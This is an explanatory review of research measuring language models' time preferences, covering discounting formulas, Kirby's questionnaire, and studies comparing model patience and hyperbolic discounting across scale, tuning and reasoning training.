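# How language model time preferences change with scale, instruction tuning and reasoning training

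## What time preference is and how it is measured in a language model

Time preference is how much the value a chooser places on an outcome depends on when it arrives. Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next year, and many will give up part of the money to avoid the wait. The more they will give up, the more impatient they are. Economists have studied time preference since the 1830s because saving and investing mean giving something up now for a benefit later. Psychologists use it as a measure of impulsiveness, notably in research on addiction.

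Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer the same time preference questions that researchers ask people, and different models answer differently. Researchers can therefore compare large models with small ones, new models with old ones, and models trained to reason at length with models that lack such training. What the answers measure largely determines whether a trend toward more patient or more orderly answers as models improve would be evidence that future AI agents (systems that act over many steps with little supervision) will pursue increasingly distant goals.

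A person may take $100 today over a payment next year out of impatience, or because the later payment might never come. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time preference" only for the first motive and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome. A choice between two payments cannot by itself separate these motives, and work on language models tends to use "time preference" in the wider sense. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses "temporal preference" for any effect of timing on how much an agent values an outcome, whatever the reason.

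### Three discounting curves

A discount function gives the share of its value that a reward keeps when it lies some way in the future. The standard one in economics, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, is exponential:

V = A × δ^D

Here A is the amount, D the delay, V the value today, and δ (delta) the discount factor, which is the share of value that remains after one period of delay. With δ = 0.95 per year, $100 due in a year is worth $95 now, and $100 due in two years is worth $90.25. The discount rate is how fast value falls with delay, about 5% a year in this example. A higher discount rate, which corresponds to a lower discount factor, means more impatience.

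Under this formula, a preference between two given rewards depends only on the time between them. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-line proof. Seen from date t, a reward at date s + τ is worth δ^(s+τ−t) / δ^(s−t) = δ^τ times as much as the same reward at date s, and this ratio does not depend on t. So a chooser who prefers the later reward today will still prefer it next month. Economists call this time consistency, and among discount functions that depend only on delay, only the exponential has it.

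People's choices often fit a hyperbola better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The parameter k sets how steeply value falls with delay. At delay D the rate of loss is k / (1 + kD), which starts at k and decreases as the delay grows. Frederick and colleagues cite an early demonstration by the economist Richard Thaler, who asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

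When the discount rate falls with delay, preferences can reverse. With k = 0.2 per day, a hyperbolic chooser offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow values the $110 at 110 / 1.2, or $91.67, and takes the $100. If both payments come 30 days later, the $100 is worth 100 / 7, or $14.29, and the $110 is worth 110 / 7.2, or $15.28, so the chooser prefers to wait for the $110. The two options are equal, at $50 each, when the $100 is five days away, and the chooser prefers the $100 when it is closer than that. An exponential chooser's preference cannot reverse this way, because both choices reduce to comparing 110 × δ with 100, whatever the value of δ.

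A third formula produces the same reversal by cruder means. In present-biased or beta-delta discounting, an immediate reward keeps its full value, and every later reward is worth

V = A × β × δ^D

with β (beta) below 1. Everything that is not immediate takes a single penalty, and after that the discounting is exponential. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.999 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth $98.90 and loses to $100 today. When both payments lie in the future the penalty falls on each of them and cancels, and the $110 wins. Cohen and colleagues report one estimate, from a model of household saving and borrowing, with β at 0.50 and δ at 0.96 a year. On those numbers a reward loses half its value merely by not being available now.

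A choice that flips when both payments are delayed equally is better evidence of present bias than a well-fitting hyperbola, because difficulty with the calculation can also produce a hyperbolic pattern. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) asked people to value delayed payments and "atemporal mirrors" of them, which were sums paid immediately after being shrunk a stated number of times, for instance $50 shrunk twelve times by 4%. People undervalued the sums that shrank once or twice and overvalued the ones that shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Fitting the beta-delta formula to these answers gave a β of 0.85, although no delay was involved. The paper attributes most of the hyperbolic shape in money choices to the difficulty of the calculation. It did not find this distortion in the direct test for flipped choices. Language models can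 also do arithmetic badly, so their answers may fit a hyperbola for the same reason.

### From choices to a discount rate

The usual instrument is the sooner-or-later choice, a forced choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. One choice reveals only which side of a line the chooser is on. To find the line, the researcher holds the sooner reward and the delay fixed and raises the later amount until the chooser switches. The amount at the switch is the indifference point. Setting the two values equal in the hyperbolic formula and solving for k gives

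k = (later amount / sooner amount − 1) / delay

The best-known ready-made set of such choices comes from *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999). They asked 56 heroin addicts and 60 controls of similar age to choose between a reward of $11 to $80 immediately and one of $25 to $85 after a delay of one week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving the reward they chose on one random trial. On average, the addicts' discount rates were twice those of the controls.

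Each of the questionnaire's 27 items has one value of k at which its two options are equally good. At the low end of the scale, one item offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Waiting adds 1/54 of the sooner amount, and dividing by 117 gives k ≈ 0.00016 per day. At the high end, another offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days. Waiting adds 54/31 of the sooner amount, so k ≈ 0.25 per day. For a hyperbolic discounter, a reward loses half its value in about 17 years at the lower k and in four days at the higher k. *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, from beezdiscounting, groups the items into nine levels of k, with a small, a medium and a large reward at each level.

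To score the answers, a researcher sorts the items by k and finds where the chooser switches from taking the immediate money to waiting. The chooser's own k lies between the k values of the items on either side of the switch. When answers switch back and forth, as they often do, the researcher picks the k that agrees with the most answers (Yeh, Tegge and colleagues, 2023, *Discounting of delayed rewards*). The share of answers that agree is the consistency score. Even random answers tend to score above one half, because the method picks the best-fitting k, so a middling score is little evidence that the chooser is consistent.

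The questionnaire has two limits that matter for language models. If a chooser always waits, it can only place k at or below 0.00016. Its scoring also assumes that discounting is hyperbolic. An exponential discounter would also get a k, so a reported k is not evidence of hyperbolic discounting.

To give the questionnaire to a model, the researcher puts each item into a prompt, asks for one of two answers, and has a program record the model's choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this and then searched for indifference points directly. They kept each item's immediate amount and delay fixed and varied the later amount by repeatedly halving a range capped at 20 times the immediate amount. Suppose a model is offered $19 now or a larger sum in 53 days. If it switches to the later sum at $25, its k on that item is about 0.006, and if it switches at $50, k is about 0.03. If it still chooses the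 $19 when the later sum is $380, there is no indifference point within the range.

Researchers must also check for biases that matter less with people. A model may pick an option because of its place in the list (order bias) or the letter attached to it, so a careful study presents every choice in both orders. The choices are also hypothetical, since nobody pays the model, and k describes a pattern in its answers rather than anything it stands to gain.

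Even in people, the measured discount rate depends on the procedure. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which participants showed higher rates for the same kind of trade-off when they worked down a list of choices than when they named their own indifference point. Cheung (2024) says in *Time preference* that the field has no methodological gold standard. A comparison between a model and a human average is therefore reliable only to the extent that the two procedures match.

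### Why no discount rate is the correct one

Economics has no correct discount rate against which to judge a model's k as too high or too low. Time consistency restricts the shape of the discount curve but not the rate, so someone who halves the value of everything with each day of delay is perfectly time-consistent. Samuelson rejected any claim that his formula showed how people ought to choose. When Frederick and colleagues reviewed estimates of people's actual rates, they found enormous variation and no convergence on an average. They attributed this partly to people weighing different considerations in different choices, which a single rate cannot represent.

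Circumstances can justify steep discounting too. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive a general rule that a chooser should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and collect it when the two rates are equal. They attribute much of the discount rate to hazard, the risk that the reward or the chooser will be gone by the time the reward is due. A reward that rises from $31 to $85 in a week grows by about 14% a day, but a chooser who sees a one-in-seven chance each day that the offer will vanish does better to take the $31. Most prompts leave such risks unstated, and a model that takes the immediate money may be assuming they exist.

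Choices about money are also hard to interpret because people can borrow and lend it. Suppose the choice is $100 today or $110 in a year, and a bank both lends and pays interest at 5%. Even a very impatient person should choose the $110, borrow about $104.76 against it, and spend that today. The choice then depends on the bank's rate, not the person's impatience. Cohen and colleagues argue that standard theory predicts this for most experiments with money. The evidence suggests that people only partly behave this way, but they do not spend each payment as soon as it arrives. In one experiment Cohen and colleagues describe, more than half of the participants who chose an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later waited more than two weeks to cash it.

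The same reasoning applies to Kirby's items. The $54-or-$55 item and the other two at its level pay about 5.9% a year for waiting, and those at the next level pay about 15%. A chooser who compared each offer with a market interest rate of 8% would take the immediate cash on the first three items and wait on the other 24, giving a k of about 0.00025, near the patient end of the scale. Advice to make this comparison is common in language models' training text. A very low k from a model could therefore mean that it places a high value on the future, or only that it has learned a standard lesson in personal finance, and answers to the questionnaire can't distinguish between the two.

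### Four things that "more rational over time" can mean

A claim that models become more rational about the future could concern any of four properties.

The discount rate measures how patient a model is. A lower rate means a more patient model but, for the reasons above, not a more rational one.

The shape of the discount curve depends on whether the discount rate stays constant or falls as the delay grows. Economists usually treat a constant rate as rational because it rules out preference reversals like the one in the $100-or-$110 example.

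A model's choices are consistent if it chooses the same option when the options are swapped or relabeled, or when the question is asked again. This differs from time consistency, because a model that discounts hyperbolically can reverse its preference as the rewards get closer and still do so at the same point every time.

Deadline coherence is whether the model chooses the option that can pay out before a deadline stated in the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some prompts gave a time horizon for the decision, such as two years. Only the $20,000 can arrive within two years, so it is the right answer at any discount rate.

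A model can score consistently on Kirby's questionnaire without weighing amount against delay. If it always takes the larger sum, it waits on all 27 items and gets the lowest possible k with perfect consistency. Swapping the order of the options doesn't change its choices, and neither does lengthening the delay. But if it is told that the money must arrive within two years, it still picks $100,000 that arrives in ten. A model that always takes the earlier sum gets the highest possible k and passes the deadline test every time. Real models can be nearly as one-sided. In tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, consistently chose the long-term option when the prompt gave no deadline, but did no better than chance when a deadline ruled that option out.

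### Kinds of model and yardsticks of progress

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so researchers usually measure its time preference by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two answers.

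An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to act as an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good responses, then adjust it toward responses that people or other AI models judge to be better. Nearly all chatbots are instruction-tuned.

A reasoning-trained model has also been trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, on problems that it works through at length before answering. A program can typically check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Reinforcement learning has its own discount factor, which gives each later step of a task less weight than the one before. Tannira and Bettencourt note that researchers mostly set it for computational convenience. This training setting does not determine how the finished model will choose between $54 today and $55 in 117 days.

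Thinking mode is a setting, chosen when a model is run, that makes it write out reasoning before it answers. The original Qwen3-4B can run with the mode on or off using the same weights, so switching it isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning. Alibaba later released separate versions, one that always writes out reasoning and one that never does. Comparing those two mixes the effect of the written reasoning with the effect of different training. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step changes its instructions but not its training.

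Larger language models are often also newer and more capable, so these properties are easy to confuse. Scale means the number of parameters in a model or the amount of computation used to train it. These two measures can rank models differently, because a small model trained on a lot of text may use more computation than a larger one trained on little. The cleanest test of scale compares models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way. Companies often keep the size of their leading models secret, in which case researchers use release date or the score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, instead.

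Comparing models by release date combines the effects of everything that changed between them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later refresh of Qwen3-4B, and both have about four billion parameters, so differences between their choices come from changes other than size. Benchmark scores can rise with size, better data or reasoning training, and mathematics scores also rise when a model gets better at the arithmetic that sooner-or-later choices require. A correlation between patience and benchmark score may therefore come from more accurate arithmetic, with no change in how the model weighs the future.

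## How patient language models are compared with people

In 2023 and 2024, researchers who gave language models sooner-or-later choices found them less patient than people. Since 2025, most have found them more patient. Newer models may really be more patient, but the studies also differ in the questions they ask, how they calculate discount rates and which people they compare the models with. Those differences alone are large enough to produce the reversal.

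### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered two OpenAI models a choice between 1,000 tokens (an imaginary currency) in one month and a larger number later. The extra wait ranged from one month to three years, and the later amount grew at one of seven interest rates between 5% and 200% a year. Neither reward was immediate, which kept present bias out of the results. Goli and Singh asked in 22 languages and listed the earlier reward first in half of the prompts.

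GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and that share stayed about the same whether waiting paid 5% or 200%. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference because the model chose by date, and the amounts affected its choices only when both rewards arrived at the same time. No discount rate describes this preference, so they didn't estimate one.

GPT-4 chose the later reward even less often, 16% of the time, but chose it more often when waiting paid more. Its estimated discount rate was 172% to 195% a year in languages such as German, which often use the present tense for future events, and 195% to 221% in languages such as English, which usually mark the future. At 200%, $100 now is worth as much as $300 in a year. The human studies that Goli and Singh cite all put the rate below 100%. The highest rate offered was 200%, so the estimate for GPT-4 depends heavily on its answers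 to the most generous offers.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, reached the same conclusion using dollar amounts. They offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately, and looked for the immediate sum at which each model switched. They first checked that each model preferred some money later to no money now, and that its valuation of the $1,000 fell as the delay grew. Six models failed, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two sizes of Llama 2, which sometimes preferred $0 now to a payment later. The three that passed, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with the same design. The hyperbolic curve closely fitted the answers of the two GPT-4 models but explained only 57% of the variation in Gemini's.

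### How GPT-4 can also look patient

On questions like Thaler's, where the chooser names the later amount, GPT-4's answers are more patient than people's. At a three-month delay, its median discount rate was 115% a year, against 277% for people. These rates assume continuous compounding, where interest earns interest at every moment, so they are lower than the equivalent ordinary annual rates. For a three-month wait, GPT-4's median answer was about a third more than the original amount, while people's was double the original amount.

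A continuously compounded rate of 115% equals an ordinary annual rate of 216%, which falls inside the range that Goli and Singh estimated for GPT-4. The two results for the model therefore agree, and the conclusions about its patience differ because the human benchmarks differ. Doubling every three months multiplies money by 16 in a year, an annual rate of about 1,500%, while Goli and Singh compared GPT-4 with people whose rates were below 100%. Part of that gap arises because people's annualised rates are highest for short waits, as in Thaler's study, so a three-month question makes almost any model look patient.

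### Later models on Kirby's questionnaire

Rios-Sialer and colleagues make the clearest recent claim that models are patient. They gave Kirby's 27 questions to two sizes of Qwen3 and to two commercial models listed only as Gemini and Claude. The discount rate, k, was 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for each of Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude. Kirby's control group had a rate of 0.013, about five to eight times as high.

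Even so, these models are patient only in comparison with people. A chooser with a k of 0.0016 wants 58% more for waiting a year, and one with a k of 0.0025 wants 91% more, both far above the interest any bank pays. The human controls look extremely impatient on this scale, since a k of 0.013 means wanting 475% more. These one-year figures assume that the hyperbola still holds beyond Kirby's longest delay.

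The differences among the models are also less certain than they look. The Qwen models ran without randomness, so each k comes from a single set of 27 answers, and the scoring method allows only certain values. The drop from 0.0025 in the smaller model to 0.0016 in the larger one may depend on a handful of choices. Changing the prompt had about the same effect on k as changing the model size, a factor of about 1.6. The default prompt told the models that they were 35 years old, with a stable job and average finances. When the researchers instead told the Qwen models that they were long-term heroin users in treatment, k rose to 0.0041 in the smaller model and 0.0025 in the larger one.

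A k can be calculated from a model's choices even if the model doesn't weigh money against time, and this may be common. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which used rewards about the size of Kirby's, most models, including some that write out their reasoning, did not show the expected pattern, in which waiting becomes steadily more attractive as the premium rises and less attractive as the delay grows.

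### Discount factors above 1

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, compared seven models with survey answers from 53 countries. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. Each had to fill in two amounts: X, the payment in one year that would be as attractive as $100 now, and Y, the equivalent payment in ten years. In the beta-delta formula these answers mean that

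100 = β × δ × X

100 = β × δ^10 × Y

Dividing one equation by the other gives δ = (X / Y)^(1/9), and substituting that into the first gives β = 100 / (δ × X). Most of the models had a higher β and δ than almost every country, which would make them less present-biased and more patient. But Erdem and Ashok report a δ above 1 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

A discount factor above 1 means that a reward is worth more if it arrives later. With a δ of 1.05 and no present bias, $100 due in a year is worth $105 today. People sometimes save a pleasant experience for later, but money is different because anyone who has $100 today can keep it and still have $100 in a year. A δ above 1 for money is therefore more likely to come from a misread question, bad arithmetic or a faulty estimate than from extraordinary patience. Erdem and Ashok interpret it as a sign that the models reason incoherently.

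The δ values above 1 probably reflect how the paper calculated or reported them, because they don't match the models' published answers. Under the formula, δ exceeds 1 only if X, the amount a model gives for waiting one year, is larger than Y, the amount it gives for waiting ten. The models' median answers ran from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten, and any combination of those gives a δ between 0.88 and 0.97.

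The paper also reports a β of 1.13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which would mean that it gives delayed rewards extra weight. The formula returns exactly this value for answers of $100 in one year and $310 in ten, the two ends of the published ranges. Those answers imply no compensation for the first year of waiting and about 13% a year after that. The model may have repeated the $100 from the question.

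The median answer to the ten-year question was $259, which is what $100 becomes after ten years at 10% compound interest. The models seem to have picked an interest rate and applied it, even though the prompt said that no calculation was needed. If so, their answers show which return they assumed rather than how patient they were.

An implausibly low discount factor can be just as suspect. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave open models a job-search problem. Each day an unemployed worker collects a benefit and receives one wage offer, which the worker can accept permanently or reject in the hope of a better one. The worker also has a stated chance of dying each day. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts implies a discount factor. The average discount factors fell between 0.2 and 0.8. In the basic version a period is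 one day, so even at 0.8 a payment due tomorrow would lose a fifth of its value.

This would make the models far more impatient than people. But the models were instructed to maximize lifetime income, so the only reason to discount future income was the stated risk of death. A model that accepts too low a wage has made an error, quite possibly because the lowest wage worth accepting is hard to work out, and the method counts that error as impatience. The wording also had a large effect. The estimated discount factor was 0.46 higher for Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.52 lower for OLMo 2 when the task was described as a job search rather than as the sale of a financial asset.

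### Is there a trend toward patience?

Most of these results can go on one scale. For each estimate, the table shows how much money in a year is worth the same as $100 now.

| Models and task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, choices between tokens (Goli and Singh) | $272–$321 | under $200 |
| GPT-4, three-month question, compounded to a year | $316 | about $1,600 |
| Qwen3-4B, Kirby's questionnaire (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | $191 | $575 |
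| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, Kirby's questionnaire (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | $158 | $575 |
| Seven models from 2024 and 2025, filling in an amount (Erdem and Ashok) | $100–$110 | $200 or more |

The values in the models' column fall by a factor of about three from GPT-4 to the later models. Those in the people's column vary by a factor of eight or more, although nothing suggests that people's patience changed that much between studies. The choice of task and participants can evidently change the result by more than the apparent trend among models.

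The difference in reward size between the tasks can't explain why the models in Ross and colleagues' experiment looked impatient with $1,000 while later ones look patient with Kirby's rewards of under $100. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports the same effect in language models, so the larger sum should have made the models in Ross and colleagues' experiment look more patient.

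The length of the delay is a more likely explanation. A model that discounts at a constant 10% a year will look much more patient than people over a week or a month. At that rate, $1,000 received in 50 years is worth less than $9 today, so the model may look impatient compared with people, whose discount rates fall as delays get longer. Kirby's delays end at six months, while those of Ross and colleagues range from one month to decades.

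When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to explain its thinking before choosing, it chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, up from 16%, and its estimated discount rate fell to between 121% and 147%. The language of the question had a similar effect when GPT-4 answered without explaining. It chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian.

The studies also differ in whose preferences they asked the model to report. Goli and Singh told the model to assume it was a survey participant, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it an age and a job, and Erdem and Ashok asked for its own preference. A model may treat all of these as requests to imitate a typical person. In a conversation printed in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a chatbot that had chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and various smaller sums was asked how it knew its answer. It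 replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate common in such experiments. Models' accounts of how they reach their answers are often unreliable, but if this one is accurate, the experiment measured what the model had learned about human impatience.

The estimation method can change whether a model appears more or less patient than people, even when the model, persona and delays stay the same. Qwen3-4B had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025, well below that of Kirby's controls, but when Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched directly for its switching points, the median k was 0.018, which is above the controls' rate.

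### Comparisons that keep the test the same

The better evidence about a trend comes from studies that asked different models the same questions. Goli and Singh found that GPT-4 was more coherent than GPT-3.5 but not more patient. GPT-4 responded to the size of the reward, which GPT-3.5 did not, but it chose to wait less often. Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern. Three of the nine models they tested passed the basic checks, and these were among the most capable, but all three were still impatient by the human standard. In the job-search problem, Cook and colleagues found that larger models more often behaved in a way that some discount factor could explain, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, accepted almost any offer.

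In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared older and newer models, and smaller and larger ones, from four companies. They asked the models questions from classic psychology experiments and classed each answer as rational, human-like or neither. On the six questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 matched the human majority on one question, Claude 3 Haiku on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. These counts don't measure discount rates, but they suggest that more capable models don't necessarily move away from human preferences toward rational ones.

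The most direct evidence of greater patience comes from *EconEvals* (2025), where Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted a lower interest rate for waiting a year than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and chose more consistently. Both models were choosing on behalf of a user and had to explain their decision, so the newer one may have become more patient, or better at giving standard financial advice.

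## The claim that larger models discount hyperbolically

The best-known claim about scale concerns the shape of the discount curve, which can change independently of patience. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that as models become more capable, the hyperbolic formula fits their choices better and the exponential formula fits them worse. The paper concluded that these models "place considerable weight on future value". The trend may be real among the models tested, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The paper's main example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably discounted the future steeply.

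### How the experiment built a discount curve

Each question offered $1,000 now or a multiple of $1,000 later. The multiples ran from 0.5 to 30 and the delays from one to 60 months. In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues told the model to reply with only "A" or "B", asked each question in both orders and repeated it ten times. The answers therefore give a probability of waiting for each offer.

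If the choice is between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum in 12 months, a model should almost never wait for $500 and almost always wait for $30,000. To find where it switches, the researchers fitted a logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, to the model's choices. The indifference point, M(12), is the multiple of the immediate sum at which the model is as likely to wait as not. If M(12) is 2.5, then $2,500 in a year is worth the same to the model as $1,000 now, so a dollar due in a year is worth 1/2.5, or 40 cents. The values of 1/M(n) for each delay of n months make up the model's discount curve.

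The researchers then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these points and compared the two by mean absolute error, the average distance between a fitted curve and the points. The difference between the formulas is easiest to see in the multiple that a chooser demands for waiting n months:

Exponential: M(n) = (1 + r)^n

Hyperbolic: M(n) = 1 + kn

Here r is a monthly interest rate. An exponential discounter demands compound interest for waiting, rather than the simple interest a hyperbolic discounter demands. Someone who wants an extra $50 on $1,000 for each month of waiting, however long the wait, discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05 per month.

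For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fitted the data closely and the exponential curve fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with capability while the exponential fit got worse. The comparison covered only these two formulas, so another might fit better than the hyperbola. It left out the beta-delta formula, which includes a single penalty for anything that isn't immediate.

### A trend with test scores, among the models that passed

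Mazeika and colleagues describe the trend as one of increasing scale, but they ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Models of very different sizes can have similar scores. Bini and colleagues list an MMLU score of 68.9 for Llama 2 70B and 68.4 for Llama 3 8B, although the first has almost nine times as many parameters. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and the larger one on about 2 trillion, so the two used similar amounts of training compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. MMLU scores may therefore follow compute better than size, but they also rise with better data and newer training methods, so the result is best read as a trend with capability rather than scale.

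The researchers also left out of the main analysis any model whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve. A model that always answers "A", for instance, has no indifference point, because averaging the two option orders makes it appear to choose the delayed reward half the time at every amount. Weak models are the most likely to fail this test. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 failed basic checks on how they valued delayed money, and the models that Mazeika and colleagues list for most of their experiments include GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Llama 2. The lower end of the trend therefore depends on which weak models happened to pass. The trend supports the narrower claim that, among models that discount coherently, the more capable ones are closer to hyperbolic.

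Less random answering in better models can't explain the whole trend, because it would improve both fits, and the exponential fit got worse. But the exponential fit could have got worse simply because some of the weaker models nearly ignored delay. A model that takes the larger sum however long the delay has a flat discount curve, which both formulas fit perfectly with a rate of zero, so the exponential error would rise once better models began to respond to delay.

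### Why the shape does not fix the level

Mazeika and colleagues base their conclusion about future value on the shape of the curve, saying that hyperbolic discounting gives greater weight to long-term outcomes. But whether it gives them greater weight depends on the discount rate. The table shows how much of its value a reward keeps for each of four choosers after different delays.

| Chooser | 1 month | 12 months | 60 months |
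|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 per month | 50% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 per month | 99% | 89% | 63% |
| Exponential, 5% a month | 95% | 56% | 5.4% |
| Exponential, 5% a year | 99.6% | 95% | 78% |

Over five years, the exponential chooser at 5% a year is the most patient of the four and the hyperbolic chooser with k = 1 is the least patient, which is the reverse of what the argument implies. The exponential chooser values a reward five years away about 50 times as much as that hyperbolic chooser does.

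The argument holds if two choosers start out equally impatient. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.05 per month and an exponential chooser with a rate of 5% a month would both need $1,050 in a month to give up $1,000 now. The hyperbolic chooser values a payment five years away at 25% of its amount, and the exponential chooser values it at 5.4%. But the experiment doesn't hold discounting over the first month fixed. If the two choosers instead agree at five years, both valuing the payment at 25%, the hyperbolic chooser places a lower value on any delayed payment due sooner. At 12 months, it values a payment at 62.5% of its amount, compared with 76% for the exponential chooser.

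At a long enough delay, any hyperbolic discount curve is above any exponential one, because simple interest eventually falls behind compound interest. The hyperbolic chooser with k = 1 per month takes about 154 years to overtake the exponential chooser with a rate of 5% a year. At that delay, each values a $1,000 payment at roughly 54 cents. The experiment stops at five years, and a curve that fits over that range may not hold for much longer delays.

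GPT-4o's choices followed the hyperbola closely and the exponential curve poorly, so the model must have discounted heavily within the five years. The two curves are hard to tell apart when a chooser discounts only a little. With k = 0.004 per month, a hyperbolic chooser values a reward five years away at 81% of its full value, and an exponential curve with the same start and end points differs from the hyperbola by only half a percentage point at 30 months. With k = 0.1, the reward keeps 14% of its value after five years, and the gap at 30 months is 13 points. By the same reasoning, the worsening exponential fits in better models could mean that those models discount more steeply.

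This conflicts with GPT-4o's answers when Erdem and Ashok asked it to name an amount. The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o, gave median answers of $110 or less when asked what payment in a year would match $100 now. At that rate, the two curves would be less than two percentage points apart over five years. GPT-4o's patience evidently depends on the task, as GPT-4's did.

The indifference points measure patience directly. If M(60) is 1.3, a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,300 in five years, and if M(60) is 20, the later amount has to be $20,000. A fall in M(60) as capability rises would show that more capable models give the future more weight, whichever curve fits. However, a low discount rate in answers about money would not amount to a long-term goal.

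### The conflict with greater rationality

In the same study, Mazeika and colleagues describe models as more like rational agents the larger they are. When they compared models' choices among 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. A hyperbolic discounter can pass both tests, because both concern preferences at one moment.

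Hyperbolic discounting fails a different test, time consistency, and the failure can cost money. The chooser described earlier, with k = 0.2 per day, prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. If promised $100 in 30 days, this chooser will pay a small fee to exchange it for $110 in 31 days. Thirty days later, the chooser will pay up to $8.33 to change back, and so ends up with the original $100 minus two fees.

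If better models are more hyperbolic, scale does not make their choices over time more rational in this sense, even if newer models answer more reliably. But the experiment did not test for preference reversals, which appear only when both rewards are delayed by the same additional time. In the experiment, the smaller reward was always available immediately.

A curve measured from today can look hyperbolic without any such reversal. Enke and colleagues found that people demanded more in total for waiting when a delay was split into two shorter ones than when they valued it whole. This suggests that they responded too little to the length of a delay. A chooser with only this flaw treats the wait from today to next month the same as the wait from month 12 to month 13, so delaying both rewards equally doesn't change the choice. The curve still flattens with delay, because a 12-month wait seems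 less than 12 times as long as a one-month wait.

### What happens when both rewards move

Bini and colleagues did delay both rewards by the same amount. In one prompt, they asked each model to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, and told it to treat the two scenarios as separate. People typically take the $100 in the first case and wait for the $110 in the second. The researchers collected 100 responses per model.

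The most advanced large model from each of four companies gave these results:

| Model | Rational | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

Three of the four models therefore reversed their preference nearly every time, but hyperbolic discounting is an unlikely explanation. A hyperbolic discounter takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow only if k is above 0.1 per day, and someone with that k would want more than $3,700 in a year to give up $100 now. Even GPT-4's choices in Goli and Singh's experiment implied a figure of only about $300.

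Present bias would explain the reversals with less extreme impatience, since a β below about 0.91 is enough. The models may also have recognised the question, which Bini and colleagues took from an example in Frederick and colleagues' widely read review. A model that has learned the example has probably also learned the usual human answer. GPT-4's rational answers don't prove exponential discounting either, because a hyperbolic chooser with any k below 0.1 would wait for the $110 in both cases.

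Bini and colleagues' broader result combines this question with five other preference questions, which cover losses, gambles and unknown odds. They also asked ten questions about beliefs, such as the chance of tails after a coin has landed heads. The next table shows the estimated percentage-point change in how often models gave each kind of answer.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
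|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger models against smaller ones | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

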